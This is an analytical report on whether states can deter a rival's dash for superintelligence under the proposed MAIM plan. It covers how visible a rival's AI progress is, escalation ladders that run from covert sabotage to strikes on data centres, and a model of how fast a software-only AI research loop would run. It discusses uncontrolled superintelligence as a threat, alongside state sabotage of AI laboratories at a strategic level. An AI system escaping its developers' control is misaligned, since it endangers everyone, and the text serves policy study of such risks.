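# How deterrence and sabotage threats between states depend on seeing a rival's AI progress

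## What a state must see before its threat can deter

Deterrence means stopping others from doing something by threatening a response they would rather avoid. It became a subject of systematic study during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other. More recently, some strategists have proposed using it to stop a state, or a company inside it, from building superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) before anyone else can react. This report calls such an attempt a dash. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed the best-known plan for deterring one, mutual assured AI malfunction, in which rivals threaten to sabotage any project that looks like a dash.

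A threat of this sort is weak because it depends on somebody noticing the dash for superintelligence. A nuclear weapons programme needs uranium or plutonium and special plants to make it, but a dash for superintelligence may need very little that those making it do not already have.

### How a frontier model comes about

Developers build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, on large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. This computing power, known as compute, is expensive. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts spending on compute and infrastructure by Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

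Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, they repeatedly adjust the model until it predicts an enormous body of text well. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as writing code or solving science problems, and the developer strengthens whatever led to good answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record of how its models have improved at the pretraining stage and said that laboratories rarely share such data.

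Alongside the training runs, researchers look for better algorithms: better ways to arrange a model's calculations, prepare its data or run the training itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts the relation as a simple product:

effective compute = compute multiplier × training compute

Training compute is the number of operations the chips perform, and the compute multiplier is how much the algorithms get out of each one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on any given piece of text, might make a training run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient, in effect quadrupling the developer's chips. The research group Epoch AI describes such gains as reaching a given capability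 with less compute. According to Kaplan, algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years, and most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

AI systems now do a growing share of this research. If they did all of it, a better model would do better research and produce a still better model, and the cycle could repeat. A software-only loop is this cycle running on only the chips a developer already has. Experts disagree about how fast it would go.

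The loop still uses chips. Cotra points out that researchers need compute to test their ideas, and Davidson notes that some improvements barely show up in small experiments and help much only in large ones. So a developer that started a loop in earnest would probably move chips to experiments from other work, such as answering customers. The existing machines would do different work, but no new buildings would go up and no shipments would arrive.

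### Threat and assurance

Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens a penalty for an act, from deterrence by denial, which makes the act less likely to succeed. A parking fine deters by punishment, while a bicycle lock deters by denial because it persuades a thief that trying is pointless. Threatening to sabotage a rival's dash for advanced AI works mostly by denial, since a wrecked project delivers nothing. Threatening something else the rival values, such as its trade or power grid, would be punishment.

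Denial discourages an attempt only if the rival has to give something up to make it, as Karl Mueller explains in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). When trying takes almost nothing, a rival may as well try even at bad odds. Mueller was writing about attacks on AI projects, but the same logic applies to the projects themselves. A dash on chips that the rival has already bought is cheaper to try than one that begins with a new data centre.

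Carrying out the threat would be a preventive attack, meaning force used against a rival that is not already attacking, to stop it from becoming stronger later. A pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that the government believes is imminent, and the standard example is Israel's strike on Egypt in 1967. Mueller notes that pre-emption may be legal and that prevention usually is not. Prevention also requires different intelligence, because a government has to forecast what its rival will become rather than judge whether existing forces are about to move. German leaders accepted war in 1914 partly because they believed that industrial growth would soon make Russia too strong to defeat, but they had overestimated how fast Russia was growing. Mueller expects the same gap between belief and fact in AI, where outsiders will struggle to follow progress precisely and leaders' beliefs about a rival's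 progress will matter more for stability than the progress itself.

A believable threat is not enough to deter a rival. In the newsletter of Harvard's Belfer Center, the political scientist Reid Pauly uses an example from the strategist Thomas Schelling to explain why. "Stop or I'll shoot" means nothing unless it also implies that those who stop will not be shot, because someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that a state needs both a credible threat of punishment for defiance and a credible assurance of restraint for compliance, whether it wants to make a rival act or keep it from acting.

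Governments tend to neglect the assurance that a rival who complies will be spared. Pauly (2025), in *When Do Threats Work?*, counted about thirteen times as many threats as assurances in American National Security Strategy documents since 1987, and cites three tallies of how often US threats have succeeded: 18, 29 and 31 per cent. Low success rates have many possible causes, and Pauly's own evidence comes from four nuclear programmes (South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran), where the demand was to give something up. Refraining from a step not yet taken may be easier. Still, a missing assurance could plausibly weaken a threat meant to stop a dash for advanced AI. So could what Pauly calls the assurance dilemma, in which steps that make a state's threat more believable make its promise of restraint less so. For instance, if a state planted malicious software in a rival's data centres to prove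 that it could shut them down, the rival would have good reason to wonder whether the shutdown was coming regardless.

### Ways of watching, and the time they take

To keep both its threat and its promise, the watching state must be able to tell whether its rival is dashing ahead in AI. It can monitor the rival in several ways.

- Satellite images show large data centres, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that even undeclared ones would be easy to find.
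- Intercepted communications, including messages taken from hacked phones and office chat, can reveal what researchers tell one another about their work.
- Human sources, such as employees whom a spy service has recruited, can explain what a project is for.
- Trade and power records help an analyst estimate how many chips a country has and how hard it is running them.
- Published work, from research papers to company announcements, shows whatever a developer has chosen to disclose, often long after the fact.

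Satellites, trade records and power records mostly measure hardware, so they can miss the difference between two laboratories with equal numbers of chips when one has found much better algorithms. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute behind a model and its scores on standard tests, but a correlation like that can hold across many years of ever-larger models and still reveal little about two such laboratories. For a software-only loop, the most informative facts are inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes numbers that would let outsiders follow events: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Satellites can't measure any of these, so a foreign government that wanted them without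 the company's help would have to get them from intercepts or from people.

Getting them also takes time. Warning time runs from the first sign of a dash that a rival could detect to the point at which the lead can no longer be undone. Response time is what the watching state needs to collect evidence, judge it, decide and act. The threat can work only if

warning time > response time

Suppose, with made-up figures, that a state needs two months to collect evidence and one month each to judge it, decide and act, for a total response time of five months. If a rival's dash gives eight months' warning, the state has three months to spare. But if the rival's research runs twice as fast after the first sign, the same progress takes four months, and the state responds a month too late even though its spies are as good as before. A doubling is realistic. Cotra, who works at the independent evaluator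 METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, reports the study's finding that capabilities there improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that judging the evidence could be the slow part. Although the evaluators had deep access to Anthropic, they found that much of the evidence the company later kept out of the public version had several plausible readings, and researchers on both sides remained significantly uncertain. An intelligence service working from stolen fragments would presumably take longer or settle for less confidence.

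The rival must also believe that the threatening state would detect its progress in time to act. But a state with a good source inside a foreign laboratory will hide that source, because the laboratory would otherwise cut it off. A rival that doesn't know about the source may conclude that it can race ahead unseen. The state might then be able to stop the rival's advance but fail to deter it.

### Misses and false alarms

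The watching state can miss a real dash, or it can raise a false alarm by mistaking ordinary activity for one. For example, it might misread a data centre that only runs a chatbot, a case that Hendrycks and colleagues raise when they argue for more openness between rivals.

Misses damage the threat, and false alarms damage the assurance. A little algebra shows how the two combine. Let *G* be what the rival expects to gain from a dash that nobody stops, and *C* what an attack would cost it, counting the loss of the project. Let *m* be the chance that the watching state misses a dash or notices it too late, and *f* the chance that it attacks a rival who was holding back. Suppose the state attacks whenever it thinks it sees a dash. Then dashing is worth *G* − (1 − *m*)*C* to the rival, and holding back is worth −*fC*. The rival does better by holding back when

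(1 − *m* − *f*) × *C* > *G*

If a state has a 30 per cent chance of missing a rival's dash (*m*) and a 20 per cent chance of a false alarm (*f*), then 1 − *m* − *f* is one half, and the threatened attack has only half its full deterrent effect. If the state did no better than a coin toss, *m* and *f* would each be 50 per cent, the result would be zero, and no attack, however severe, would give the rival a reason to hold back. The calculation is crude because it assumes that an attack harms the rival equally whether or not it was dashing, and that the rival knows both error rates, when in reality it would be guessing at them. But it shows why a state that sees its rival poorly cannot keep making up for it with bigger threats.

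If a state lowers its bar for attacking without getting better evidence, it will miss fewer real threats but act on more false alarms. Only better evidence reduces both kinds of error. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that intelligence on a rival's AI progress is unlikely ever to be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

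States often try to set a threshold by announcing a red line, an act that they have said or implied will bring a response. Mueller writes that explicit red lines make threats more credible but also let an opponent go right up to the line safely. In AI research, it is hard to say where to draw the line. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter research that AI systems carry out fully autonomously, which they distinguish from the AI-assisted research that laboratories already do. A laboratory could move from assisted to autonomous research by handing AI systems a few more tasks each month, in the same buildings and on the same chips.

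## The 2025 proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called their plan mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each superpower could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack. They predicted that states would sabotage any project that was about to give a rival sole possession of superintelligence, and recommended that governments accept this and make it orderly. Debate over MAIM has often confused the prediction with the recommendation.

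### Why a state would sabotage its rival

The prediction starts from the power a lead in AI could bring. Hendrycks and colleagues compared a state with the only superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) put more weight on the pace of weapons development than on any single weapon. A state with superhuman scientists could develop and field new weapons faster than its rivals, perhaps including some that would disable their nuclear forces.

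Rivals have reason to stop a state from building superintelligence whether or not that state can control it. If the state keeps control, it can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, the system endangers everyone, including the state that built it, so even an ally might want the project stopped. A promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes wouldn't remove these concerns. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which would take little comfort from such a promise by the United States.

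States could also act against the danger. Frontier AI runs on billions of dollars' worth of chips, in buildings so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years, and that security at most laboratories is lax enough for a capable intelligence service to get in. They think a state that faced a mortal threat and had the means to stop it would use them.

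*Superintelligence Strategy* claimed that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already described the position of the leading AI powers. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the same authors, more cautiously predicted that MAIM would become the default as nations recognized the danger. The cautious version fits the evidence better. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Michael Mazarr reports that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. He also reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

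Critics also doubt that superintelligence would let a state dominate its rivals. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that China has been only about six months behind the United States, that it could probably steal an American model, and that well-protected nuclear forces might survive a rival's lead in AI. James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI could ever make a disarming nuclear strike reliable, because nobody can test one in real conditions and the defender can use decoys or keep its equipment off networks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of a few months could become enormous once one side's research sped up. Fearon may well be right, but a state that wrongly feared being disarmed could still attack.

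### The act they most want to deter

Hendrycks and colleagues call that speedup an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research and development. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes a post in which Hendrycks gave the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Hendrycks predicted that this would probably take months and that outsiders could detect and disrupt it.

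A recursion combines both dangers. It could turn a small lead into a decisive one, and people would supervise AI systems least while those systems were designing their successors. Companies also intend to pursue one. Hendrycks and Khoja cite Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, on how a temporary lead could become durable, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, on doing a decade's research in a year or even a month.

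The appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* lists highly sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology as two other capabilities that would be critical. A tester could look for either in a finished model, but no such test would reveal a recursion, because it is a way of developing AI.

### The ladder, and what an attacker must know

An escalation ladder is a series of responses, from mild to severe, that gives the other side a chance to back down before each new step. Hendrycks and colleagues propose one in which physical strikes on a rival's AI project are a last resort. They call any attack on such a project a maiming attack. An attacker needs some knowledge before it can take each step.

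1. Espionage does no damage by itself, but an intelligence service has to decide which companies and which teams to watch, and it may choose the wrong ones.
2. Covert sabotage requires the most detailed knowledge. The attacker has to know which piece of work matters, how the laboratory does it and how closely the staff check their results. Abecassis notes that developers track a model's performance carefully during pretraining and can go back to an earlier saved copy, so even a successful attempt may cost them only time. The attacker also needs a source in place afterwards to learn whether the sabotage worked.
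3. An overt cyberattack demands less knowledge of the research and more confidence about its purpose, because the victim will know that somebody attacked and may retaliate. The attacker must know which facilities the project uses and who else depends on them.
4. A physical attack on data centres requires their location, which satellites can supply, and good reason to think that destroying them would end the project. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The attacker must also know how the other side will interpret the strike. China's long-range missiles, according to Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, don't seem to allow an attack that Washington would recognise as non-nuclear.
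5. Wider hostilities threaten things that have nothing to do with AI. The attacker must know what the rival's leaders value more than superintelligence, and must be about as sure as a government can be that the dash is real.

As an attacker moves up the escalation ladder, it needs to know less about how a project works and more about what the project is for. A state that loses its sources inside a laboratory therefore loses the options on the lower rungs first. It can still launch missiles, but with worse evidence to justify doing so. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which defends MAIM as an alternative to a race, warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

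According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MAIM would therefore require laboratories to be secure enough to keep their models from criminals and terrorists, yet open enough for rival governments to follow their progress and sabotage it. Delaney concludes that anyone who favours MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI laboratories. A laboratory that improved its security for ordinary commercial reasons, such as preventing theft, would unintentionally weaken the arrangement.

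### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, it disrupts a rival's project as soon as it sees the project as an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. By the usual definition it is preventive, since the rival is becoming stronger but is not about to attack. Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. He argues that the superpowers avoided war with each other during the Cold War because neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM calls for striking first.

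Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that made nuclear deterrence work:

- a clear red line
- attacks that the victim can see coming
- an attacker whom the victim can identify
- weapons that survive a first strike
- retaliation that reliably succeeds
- weapons that don't escape their owner's control
- rivals who all understand the arrangement

Critics think that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) lacks most of the conditions for deterrence and that the rest are doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are the wrong conditions, because MAIM depends neither on retaliation nor on attribution, which means working out who carried out an attack. Their reply explains why MAIM doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike, but states would still need to see a rival's AI progress. If anything, a state that acts in advance needs to see more than one that retaliates, since a missile launch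 is a single event that satellites can detect within minutes.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that sabotage can stop a project whether or not the victim learns who did it. But they also want it to serve as a warning. If talks fail, they write, a rival will learn from early escalations that it has crossed a line. A laboratory whose model trains badly may blame its own code. If it finds the sabotage but can't trace it, its government doesn't know whose terms to meet, and nobody can offer it a credible promise of restraint. Anonymity therefore makes sabotage much less useful as a warning, even though it protects the attacker. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller raises the opposite worry, that threats of punishment do little to discourage attacks nobody can trace.

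### Staying informed

To keep rivals' progress visible, Hendrycks and colleagues wanted states to keep spying on one another's AI projects, to watch chips, data centres and the work of leading scientists, and to distinguish threatening projects from ordinary services. They also hoped that states would later agree to inspections, carried out with the help of AI. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks these measures would fall short, and he describes four problems in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

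The most basic problem is that the proxies for a rival's AI progress are poor. Counts of chips and data centres miss better algorithms, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 when its cheaply trained R1 model surprised Washington. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. He also imagines them missing a powerful new model design. Hendrycks and Khoja don't defend the proxies in detail. They argue that laboratories leak, so a well-resourced state can get the information directly. That is probably true today, but a state that obtains documents may not understand them. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR's evaluators were uncertain how fast the company's research was speeding up.

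Arnold worries that a breakthrough could happen too fast for a rival to understand it in time. A government that suspects one must either wait for better information or attack based on what it has. It also knows that the other side is making the same calculation, so each has a reason to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, recursive AI improvement would take months to years to produce superintelligence, not days or weeks, which would leave plenty of time.

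Even if that is right, climbing the escalation ladder takes time. In the earlier made-up example, with eight months' warning and a five-month response, the watching state has three months left after its first act of sabotage. If each further rung took six weeks to try and to judge, it could climb two more. A state with less time would have to give up the slow climb, which makes MAIM safer by giving the rival a chance to back down.

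Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, greater openness would let states commit to earlier ones. This brings them close to Abecassis, who thinks that a state that reacts only when AI systems capable of a recursion are deployed has waited as long as it possibly could. He would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large amounts of compute in one place, which outsiders can see. An earlier line would delay some of the benefits of AI. His line is the better choice for a threat that depends on seeing a rival's progress, though it would also forbid much that companies now do openly.

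The third problem is that development is dispersed. Arnold counts at least a dozen laboratories working on frontier models in the United States alone, many of them spread over several sites. He expects China to find it easier to track its rival's progress, because American laboratories guard their secrets badly, while leading Chinese firms have close ties to a state that monitors its own citizens to catch spies. The Chinese habit of publishing models reduces this advantage somewhat.

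Hendrycks and Khoja reply in effect that the hardware is still concentrated, and that a state trying to hide or protect it would lose time and money it needed for the race. That seems right for the largest projects, but the imbalance remains, and it matters because MAIM is supposed to be mutual. If China can see into American laboratories and the United States can see little of China's, only the American side has much reason to fear detection.

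Finally, spying can itself provoke a rival. The access that lets a state follow a rival's research also lets it steal the results, and the rival can't easily tell which is happening. Arnold expects states to respond with more secrecy and with false information that makes their own programmes look less advanced. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology without any new doctrine, but this doesn't remove the suspicion of theft.

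### Does poor sight count against MAIM?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published the same month as the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned that a state might attack too soon. They argued that, with no clear threshold to watch for, each side would study the other almost to the point of paranoia, and they feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

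Hendrycks and Khoja accept that this could happen but deny that MAIM would be the cause. They say any race to superintelligence would leave rivals frightened and poorly informed, and a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose war if it lost hope of sabotaging the leaders or stealing their models. They think escalation is unavoidable among rational states that don't cooperate. They argue that MAIM lowers the danger by adding agreed steps of escalation, talks about red lines and eventually inspections.

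This reply only partly succeeds. A government that had never heard of MAIM could still bomb a data centre in a panic, so the proposal didn't create the problem. But some policies work better than others when governments can't see a rival's AI progress clearly. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments now regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. That norm restrains a nervous government with weak evidence.

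Hendrycks and Khoja expect the norm to shift and would welcome the change. They compare it to nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930 and later became ordinary. Governments would then presumably act on weaker evidence than they would now, and so on more false alarms. The ladder partly offsets this, because a small act of sabotage committed by mistake does less harm than a mistaken missile strike. Mazarr prefers a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI. With the same poor intelligence, that promise would lead to fewer mistaken attacks, at the risk of failing to stop a real dash.

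Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the RAND group's description of sabotage threats as coercive. They regard a bid for total dominance as the coercive act and sabotage as self-defence. This argument works only if the rival is really making such a bid, so a government that can't distinguish one from ordinary research can't know whether its sabotage is self-defence.

Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami-slicing" problem with red lines, in which a state advances in steps so small that no single one seems to justify an attack. Abecassis adds that a model built to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, whatever its developers intended. Even developers can't reliably predict a new model's abilities, and they can extend those abilities after training by giving the model better tools.

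Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation on its own is a clear enough line. They add that, more importantly, a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out exactly how destructive it would have to be. Laws that require people to act "reasonably" also restrain them without defining the word. Delaney similarly notes that nobody has spelled out what a Russian jet must do in NATO airspace before an ally shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that allies would never respond.

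These examples show that a vague threshold can deter, and that Wildeford and Delaney's demand for a clear red line is too strict. But in each one only the limit is vague, and the act itself is easy to see. A blackout affects millions of people, a jet appears on radar, and a court hears evidence before it decides what was reasonable. With AI research, the watching state may not know how far its rival has gone, and the rival may be aware of that. A rival that can't predict the response has reason to be careful, but it has much less reason if it expects nobody to notice. The reply therefore answers Wildeford and Delaney's objection about precision but not Arnold's objection about visibility.

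Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of attack will give states leverage to demand inspections, which would give them a better view of their rivals' AI progress. Abecassis calls this circular, because the threat is meant to make monitoring possible, but a state can't make a believable threat over a line it can't already monitor. He suggests that a state might have to threaten other things first, including things unrelated to AI.

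The problem is less circular than he suggests, because a state could begin with ordinary spying, which works well while laboratories are poorly protected, and use what it learned to press for inspections. But Hendrycks and Khoja also say that a rival that hardened its projects and refused to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions. A laboratory has innocent reasons to protect itself against criminals and competitors, and a government has innocent reasons to keep foreigners out of its country's laboratories. Treating either as proof of a dash would be another source of false alarms.

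### Delaney's estimate

Delaney later reviewed the whole debate, including the reply by Hendrycks and Khoja, and put numbers on it. For simplicity he assumes that the United States leads and that China is the state that might attack, although he thinks Russia may have more reason to, since it can't otherwise compete in AI. MAIM then slows American AI development if China expects a US superintelligence to ruin it, China attacks as a result, and the United States backs down:

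0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

The 70 per cent is his estimate of the chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power, meaning either that the Communist Party would fall or that the country would stop being a great power. He expects Chinese leaders to become much more alert as AI's effects become obvious, and American laboratories to be too insecure to keep Chinese spies out. But he notes that influential people in China are more likely than those in America to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. He also thinks that foreseeing the effects of an unprecedented technology is far harder than spying on it, so China could understand American research accurately and still fail to see where it was heading.

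Given that fear, Delaney estimates a 60 per cent chance that China attacks effectively, meaning that it delays American AI by at least six months. He finds the strategic logic strong, because no American promise could bind the United States once it had overwhelming power. But he thinks the fear of nuclear escalation, the hope of keeping up by copying American models, and the lack of a clear red line make an attack less likely. He also doubts that institutions would readily start such attacks, though a war over Taiwan would make them easier to consider.

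He also gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war, because he believes that a determined China could do real damage without nuclear weapons and that Americans care much more about avoiding a major war than about dominating the world with AI. The United States might instead think that China was bluffing, because China did not act on many of its past "final warnings", or it might carry on in underground or scattered data centres.

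None of these numbers comes from data, and small changes to them make a large difference to the result. Adding ten points to each gives about 39 per cent, and subtracting ten gives 15.

The 25 per cent is also not quite the chance that the threat works, because Delaney counts only attacks that cause a delay. This leaves out the case in which the United States holds back because it expects an attack, which is what successful deterrence would look like. He does acknowledge that if Washington expected China to attack and expected itself to give in, its best strategy might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly. But a threat that pushed research out of sight would defeat its purpose, since China would then know less about US progress than before.

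Delaney treats the three steps as largely independent, but all three probably depend on the speed of AI progress. He thinks a transition to superintelligence over months to years would be slow enough for China to notice and fast enough for the United States to gain a decisive lead. If the transition were much slower, the lead might never appear. If it were much faster, it could surprise China, leave no time to escalate step by step, and make any attack come too late to change American minds, which would lower all three of his estimates.

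## An AI research loop on hardware that already exists

All three of Delaney's estimates depend on how fast AI improves. It could improve rapidly through a software-only loop, which would be especially hard to see. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that a developer can put an improved system to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. To deter such a loop, a rival would have to notice it from outside in time to act.

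### How far AI has taken over AI research

People still direct AI research, but they do less and less of it themselves. Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, cite figures from Anthropic. The AI share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI finished with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) cite a figure from OpenAI, where coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August. They caution that running time doesn't measure how much research the agents get done.

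Research requires deciding which experiments to run as well as writing code. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. In an early demonstration, an automated pipeline generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can be less strict than the main conference. Chan and colleagues caution that success on benchmarks doesn't always make real work more productive. But choosing experiments well matters a great deal on fixed hardware, because it lets a developer learn more from the same chips.

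The loop still needs people. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced staff can finish in hours or days. They judge that productivity gains from automation haven't yet reached the level that would trigger runaway progress, though newer systems are probably getting close.

The loop may not begin on any single day. Davidson and Houlden (2025) modelled a mixed workforce in which AI does a growing share of the labour as it becomes more efficient. If that happens, a watching state would be looking for a gradual change in how a company works.

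### What would change, and who could see it

A loop would improve the code and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) inside the company, and shift chips from customers to research. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so governments are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance of power. A software-only loop is an extreme case because the things outsiders can count, such as buildings and chips, don't change.

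Satellite images would show the same halls and cooling equipment whether or not the loop was running. Infrared images can reveal how busy a site is, but a company short of chips keeps the ones it has in use whatever they are running.

Trade records would show no unusual purchases. Power records might reveal a little more, because customers use AI mostly during their working day, while automated research can run all night. Moving chips from customers to research could therefore flatten the daily rise and fall in a data centre's power consumption. But ordinary training runs and overnight work for business customers can flatten it too, so an analyst who treated a flat curve as evidence that a rival had switched chips to automated research would raise many false alarms.

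Staff would have to discuss the change, so intercepted messages could reveal it directly. But as AI takes over the research, staff would have less to discuss. Instructions would pass between programs on the company's own network, and an intelligence service would have to break into that network and work out which of an enormous number of machine-written messages mattered.

A recruited employee could report things that satellites can't photograph, such as a decision to move half the chips from customers to experiments. Chan and colleagues worry that people who take less part in AI research will lose the expertise to find and fix problems. That loss would also make them less useful as informants as the loop went on.

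Published work would reveal little. Developers use their newest systems internally first, as Chan and colleagues note, so a lot of automation could happen without outsiders knowing. Customers might notice slower service, tighter usage limits or a delayed product, but an ordinary chip shortage has the same effects.

### A model of the loop

How much time a watching state has depends on how fast the loop runs. Economists usually model research as a race between effort and difficulty, in which more researchers produce more ideas but the easy ideas run out. Let *S* be the software level, meaning how much useful AI work a developer gets from each chip, and let *E* be the research effort going in at a given moment. Then

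growth rate of *S* ∝ *E*^*a* / *S*^*b*

Here *a* is how strongly extra effort speeds up progress, and *b* is how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves. The growth rate is in percent per day, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

When AI does all the research on fixed hardware, better software also means more researchers. Doubling *S* lets the same chips run twice as many of them, so *E* is proportional to *S*. Replacing *E* with *S*, and writing *r* for *a*/*b*, gives

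growth rate of *S* ∝ *S*^(*b*(*r* − 1))

The return to research effort, *r*, is roughly how many times the software doubles each time the total effort spent on it doubles. If *r* is above 1, the growing workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer. If *r* is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same amount of time.

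In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that software has recently improved about sixfold a year, doubling every 141 days. If *b* is 1, close to the average of 1.01 that Chan and colleagues use, and full automation immediately makes research three times as fast, the first doubling takes 47 days. If it makes research ten times as fast, the first doubling takes 14 days. Each later doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before if *r* is 1.2, and 1.15 times as long if *r* is 0.8. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better, which would take nearly four years at today's pace.

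| Pace when the loop starts | Ten doublings at *r* = 1.2 | At *r* = 1 | At *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times today's | about 270 days | about 470 days | about 950 days |
| Ten times today's | about 80 days | about 140 days | about 285 days |

Nobody knows whether ten doublings would produce superintelligence, but suppose they would give a lead no rival could undo. The earlier made-up example had a response time of five months (about 150 days). If the loop took 950 days, a state could miss the first two years and still respond in time. If it took 270 days, the state would have to notice by about day 120, when the software was already eight times better. If it took 80 days, the state would be too late even with a perfect source from the first day. A government that prepared in advance and cut its response to two months would still have only about three weeks to notice the 80-day loop.

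The starting speed matters as much as *r*. A loop that starts at three times today's pace and keeps accelerating covers ten doublings in about 270 days, while one that starts at ten times today's pace and keeps slowing down takes about 285. A watching state would have almost the same amount of time to respond in either case. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives an example in which the first doubling takes three days and *r* is 0.9. Progress would slow down throughout, yet the first year would still bring about five years of progress at today's rate.

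### Estimates of the return to research

Eth and Davidson estimate *r* by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew, relying mostly on work by Epoch AI. For computer vision, the central estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, though these are less relevant to today's AI. Eth and Davidson then adjust upwards, because the data leave out improvements that developers make after training and new abilities that don't show up as efficiency. They think correcting for each omission could raise *r* by up to a factor of two, and their best guess is between 1 and 4. Much of the upper part of that range comes from their judgement about the adjustments. They conclude that the first systems able to fully automate AI research could produce dramatically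 better ones within months.

Chan and colleagues use later estimates, with central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. In two of the three, the range of likely values extends well below 1. Using the averages, they calculate that each doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before, and that the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about 17 months, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. They assume the first doubling takes four and a half months, as it does now, so full automation brings no sudden jump. If full automation instead tripled the pace on the first day, the tenfold increase would take less than six months.

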